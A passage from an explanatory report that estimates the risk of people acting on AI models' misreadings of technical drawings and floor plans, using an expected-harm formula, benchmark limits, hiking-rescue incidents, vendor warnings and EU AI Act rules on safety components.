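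The walk has to happen before anyone depends on the answer, because a guest in a smoke-filled corridor can't try out two routes. It also has to cover the whole connection. A worker who goes straight to V-22 and finds it correctly labelled has confirmed only that the valve exists. Pipes may disappear behind insulation, through a wall or under the floor, and two similar pipes that enter a wall together may come out in a different order. A worker who can't follow the pipe is still unsure which pipe is which, as they would be at a crossing on the drawing.

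## Estimating the risk when people act on a reading

Checking a model's answer by following a pipe through a plant takes much longer than asking the question, so people need a way to decide which answers to check. A misreading does harm only if the model gets a decisive element wrong, nobody notices, someone acts on the answer, and the action causes damage. An element is decisive if getting it wrong changes what the person should do. For the leaking pump P-1, a wrong label on a distant tank would not be decisive, but naming V-22 instead of V-21 is.

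### Multiplying along the chain

If people use a model $N$ times, the expected harm is

$$H = N \times P(M)\times P(U\mid M)\times P(A\mid M,U)\times P(D\mid M,U,A)\times S$$

$M$ means that the model makes a decisive misreading, $U$ that nobody notices it, $A$ that someone acts on it, and $D$ that the action does damage. $S$ is the average severity of that damage. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

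Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company asks a model 1,000 questions about its drawings. The model makes a decisive misreading in 20 of its answers (2%). Nobody notices 12 of these (60%), and someone acts on half of those 12, which results in six wrong actions.

If one wrong action in ten does damage, and the damage costs €20,000 on average, the expected harm is €12,000, or €12 per question. If the model saves ten minutes of a technician's time per question, at €60 an hour, it saves €10, so the company would lose €2 per question by using it. A check that halves the share of unnoticed errors would reduce the expected harm by €6 per question, and would be worth doing if it cost less than €6. Money is a poor measure when the damage could be a death, but the same multiplication gives the expected number of injuries.

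The 60% has to be the share of all misreadings that people miss, not an average across pages. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions concern typed pages, where the model misreads 1% and people miss 30% of the errors. The other half concern drawings, where the model misreads 3% and people miss 90% of the errors. Averaged across the two kinds of page, the rates are still 2% and 60%, but the number of unnoticed errors is $500\times0.01\times0.3 + 500\times0.03\times0.9 = 15$ instead of 12. Errors on drawings are more common and harder to notice, so it is safer to estimate the risk separately for each kind of page.

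### Why a benchmark score cannot fill in the first term

If a model scores 98% on a benchmark, 2% may still be the wrong error rate to put into the formula, because the benchmark's questions can be easier or harder than the ones people ask at work. The questions in *LED-BENCH* are designed to require several pieces of evidence, so its error rates are probably too high for a simple lookup. Error rates measured on clean, computer-filled forms would be too low for old scans.

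The scoring may also count the wrong things, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's missing answers in the line-following tests. A benchmark may give partial credit to an answer that omits the one valve that matters.

Scores for closely related skills can differ widely too. In the tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-5 solved every fully specified text map. When the researchers gave it five pictures from a walk, in order, and asked which way the route turned, it answered correctly 64% of the time. Most models scored between 40% and 60% on that task, and they tended to answer "right" whatever the pictures showed. In a third task, GPT-5 had to work out from written directions which way a person ended up facing. It scored 98% on the easy version, 82% on the normal one and 100% on the hard one, so a developer who ran only the hard version would have missed the errors it made on the other two.

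The scores on the text tasks also come from repeating single prompts, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would fail on other maps or directions.

Even 100 right answers to 100 different questions would leave a lot of doubt. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent questions, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

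$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 questions this is 3%, which is more than the 2% in the invented example. Supporting a claim of 2% takes about 150 error-free answers, and supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Chemist Eye* (2025) tested whether two small models could use a map of a laboratory to move robots away from an accident. One setup succeeded in all ten trials, but a system that fails a quarter of the time would still do so in about one of every 18 sets of ten trials. The most frequent error across the tests was leaving a robot close to the accident, which is also the error most likely to do damage.

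A company can get a better estimate by testing the model on its own pages. It would need to ask a few hundred questions with known answers, use the same settings as its staff, and count only the errors that would have changed what someone did. It would also have to repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

### Four uses of the same reading

The later terms depend more on the situation than on the model. Time pressure affects whether anyone checks the answer, access to a second source affects whether a check can reveal the error, and how easily the action can be reversed affects how much damage follows.

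| Use | Time to check | Can people undo a mistake? | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an evacuation drill | days | yes, by changing the plan | the building, staff who know it |
| Escaping a fire | seconds | often not | exit signs, if visible |
| Drafting a maintenance plan | days or weeks | yes, until work starts | CAD file, site walk, colleagues |
| Isolating live equipment | minutes or hours | not once it is open | the pipe itself, a pressure or voltage test |

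The next table gives each use the same model and the same 20 decisive misreadings in 1,000 uses. All the percentages are invented.

| Use | Nobody notices | Someone acts | Damage follows | Harmful outcomes per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an evacuation drill | 10% | 90% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Escaping a fire | 95% | 90% | 20% | 3.4 |
| Drafting a maintenance plan | 30% | 50% | 5% | 0.15 |
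| Isolating live equipment | 50% | 90% | 30% | 2.7 |

With these numbers, using the model's reading to escape a fire is about 190 times as risky as using it to plan a drill, although the model reads equally well in both cases. Slightly different guesses would rank isolating equipment as riskier than escaping a fire, so the order of those two isn't meaningful. Both would still be riskier than the two planning tasks even if the guesses changed a lot.

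An error in an evacuation plan is less dangerous in a drill than in a real fire, because the drill also checks the plan against the building. If the plan sends people through a wall, they find out when they reach it, and nobody is in danger. Someone in a real fire would also find out at the wall, but may have no time left to turn back.

A maintenance plan that relies on a model's reading is safe only while people treat it as a draft. Suppose an engineer asks a model which valve isolates P-1, copies "V-22" into the plan and means to check it later. Two weeks afterwards, a worker receives a printed work order that names V-22. The work order doesn't show that the number came from a chatbot, and the worker has more reason to trust it than a chat window. The error now belongs in the fourth row of the table instead of the third, although nobody decided to take that risk.

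Unlike someone escaping a fire, a worker isolating live equipment can stop. Isolation procedures normally include a test for remaining pressure or voltage before anyone opens the equipment. If the worker has closed V-22 by mistake and then safely opens a drain on P-1, caustic soda will keep flowing and reveal the error, whatever the drawing or the model indicated. A company that lets workers rely on the model's answer instead of this test loses its best protection.

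### Compared with what?

Two per cent may sound bad or good depending on the alternative. The harm that a model adds is

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with model}} - H_{\text{without model}}$$

and the second term is never zero, because people misread drawings too. On the structural drawings in *DrawingVQA*, experienced professionals did much better than Gemini 3 Pro, but undergraduates did worse. The same model could therefore add errors in an engineering office and remove them where nobody has the training.

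Tiredness also changes the comparison. Suppose a technician at the end of a night shift makes a decisive misreading 4% of the time, twice the model's hypothetical rate. But the technician traces the line with a finger and often notices when they lose their place, so only 30% of these errors go unnoticed, compared with 60% of the model's. In 1,000 readings, the technician makes $40\times0.3=12$ unnoticed errors and the model makes $20\times0.6=12$. On these numbers the two are equally risky, but comparing only their accuracy would favour the model.

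A fairly unreliable model might still help someone who has no usable plan. If a corridor has an exit at only one end, a guest who picks a direction at random is right half the time, so a model that is right 85% of the time is a clear improvement. Hotel guests are rarely in this situation, because they have to stand in front of the plan to photograph it. They could read the plan or follow the exit signs faster than they could upload a photograph and wait for a reply. Blind people are in this situation much more often, because they can't use the plan on the wall. The navigation system by Ayanzadeh and Oates failed on most of the long routes on one floor, which is too unreliable for an emergency but might be acceptable for finding a classroom with help nearby.

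A wrong answer can be worse than no answer, because having no plan can also make people careful. They ask a member of staff, or walk slowly and look for signs. Someone given confident directions may do neither.

The model may also change $N$. If it halves the harm per job, but three times as many people attempt the job because they no longer think they need an expert, total harm rises by half. Accuracy tests don't measure this effect.

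### Incidents on record

Few public reports describe harm from a misread image or document. In the best-reported recent cases, people acted on a chatbot's advice, but the advice did not involve reading an image.

In August 2026, three novice hikers used Google's Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California. According to Engadget's *PSA*, Gemini told them to prepare for an eight-hour trek, and they packed food and water for a short climb. They set out at 3 a.m. on 30 August and reached the summit 16 hours later. They lost the route while descending in the dark, and the phone they were using to navigate with AllTrails ran out of power. One of them injured a knee. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that they spent the night in a canyon and that rangers and volunteers found them the next morning.

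This case began with a bad estimate rather than a misreading, but it followed the later steps of the chain. The hikers also had a chance to notice the error. Their eight hours were up by 11 a.m., and at noon, when rangers recommend turning back, they were still far from the top, yet they climbed for another seven hours.

It is less clear how much of the harm to attribute to Gemini. The headline of CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* (2026) refers to "incorrect AI information", and the sheriff's office called relying on Gemini a critical misstep because of its advice on food and water. But Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that "it wasn't terrible information" and that the hikers had made bad decisions of their own. He also said AI could give inexperienced hikers too much confidence, which is how $N$ grows. OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads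 to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes Gemini's contribution as indirect. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so the rangers' and the sheriff's accounts deserve more weight.

Meyers had seen two other incidents involving AI that year, and none in earlier years. In one, a visitor was camping in a prohibited area that ChatGPT had recommended. In the other, a visitor carried a printed map produced by an AI, which Meyers described as terrible. The map case is the closest to this report's subject, although the AI had drawn the map rather than read one. A year earlier, two hikers near Vancouver had to be rescued from snowy trails after following a route from ChatGPT, according to OECD's *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* (2025).

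The small number of recorded accidents is weak evidence that the risk is low. The hikers' use of Gemini became known because they told a deputy about it and mountain rescues attract reporters. An accident report from a plant may record that a worker closed the wrong valve but not where the worker got the valve number. If the worker notices the mistake in time, there may be no report. Accidents may also be rare because few people rely on models for such work yet, which would not make any single use safe.

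### What the providers warn about

Providers warn against relying on their models for exact positions. Anthropic says in its current guide that the coordinates and locations Claude gives are approximate, and that its counts may be imprecise, especially for many small objects. Anthropic tells developers to verify Claude's readings of images in high-stakes uses, and not to use Claude for "tasks requiring perfect precision" without human oversight.

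OpenAI warns that its models struggle with precise spatial localisation, such as identifying chess positions, and may misread rotated images. They may also have trouble with graphs that mix solid, dashed and dotted lines. This matters on a P&ID, where line style often distinguishes a pipe from an instrument signal. In the same list, OpenAI advises against using the models for medical advice but does not mention evacuation or industrial equipment. Its general usage policies also apply.

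Google Cloud's *Document understanding* warns that, in PDFs, Gemini models are not precise at locating text or objects, may give only approximate counts, and may hallucinate when they read handwriting. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* gives a broader warning about Amazon's Nova models, mentioning layout analysis as well as locating things precisely.

In August 2025, Anthropic also said that Claude's spatial reasoning was limited and that it might struggle with layouts. The current guide has the narrower warning about coordinates and locations. Models have improved since then, but the results on floor plans and process drawings suggest that the older warning is still useful. The current lists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't mention false connections, such as reporting a door where the plan shows a wall.

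Anthropic's 2024 *Claude 3 Model Card* advised against using the models on their own where "an incorrect answer could cause harm". Such warnings are sensible, but they include no error rates, so they can't be used to estimate any term of the formula. They are also mostly in pages for developers, which a hotel guest is unlikely to read.

### When EU law treats a model as a safety component

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, including some that are high-risk because they are safety components. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

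A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider determines the intended purpose. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or efficiency do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

A tool for finding pages in a manual would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while a tool sold for choosing isolation valves could fall inside it. A general drawing assistant that workers also ask about valves is harder to classify, because its provider can describe it as user assistance even though a wrong answer could lead to an injury. The European Commission's guidelines on classification could help here, but they were still not final in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital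 Omnibus*.

A safety component is high-risk only if it also falls into one of the categories in the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked.

| Where the safety component is | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
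| Products under certain EU safety laws, such as lifts or pressure equipment, that need a third-party assessment (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, through separate rules under the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

The same valve assistant could therefore be high-risk at a gas supplier but not at the invented chemical plant, unless it were part of a regulated product there. The Annex III duties were originally due in August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For machinery, only a few provisions of the AI Act will apply directly, and the Commission has to write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*).

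Several of the duties correspond to steps from page to harm. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it and state its accuracy in the instructions, which relates to the first term. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias, which relates to the second. It must make the system keep logs and must report serious incidents, which could eventually add to the thin public record. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people.

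A company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk product can become the provider under the law and take on these duties. The chatbot's original developer must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Employers whose staff use AI at work already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of what the staff know and what they use the system for. The European Union does not require employers to guarantee any particular level of literacy, so an employer could comply and still have a technician who has never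 heard that a model can misread which pipes connect in a diagram.
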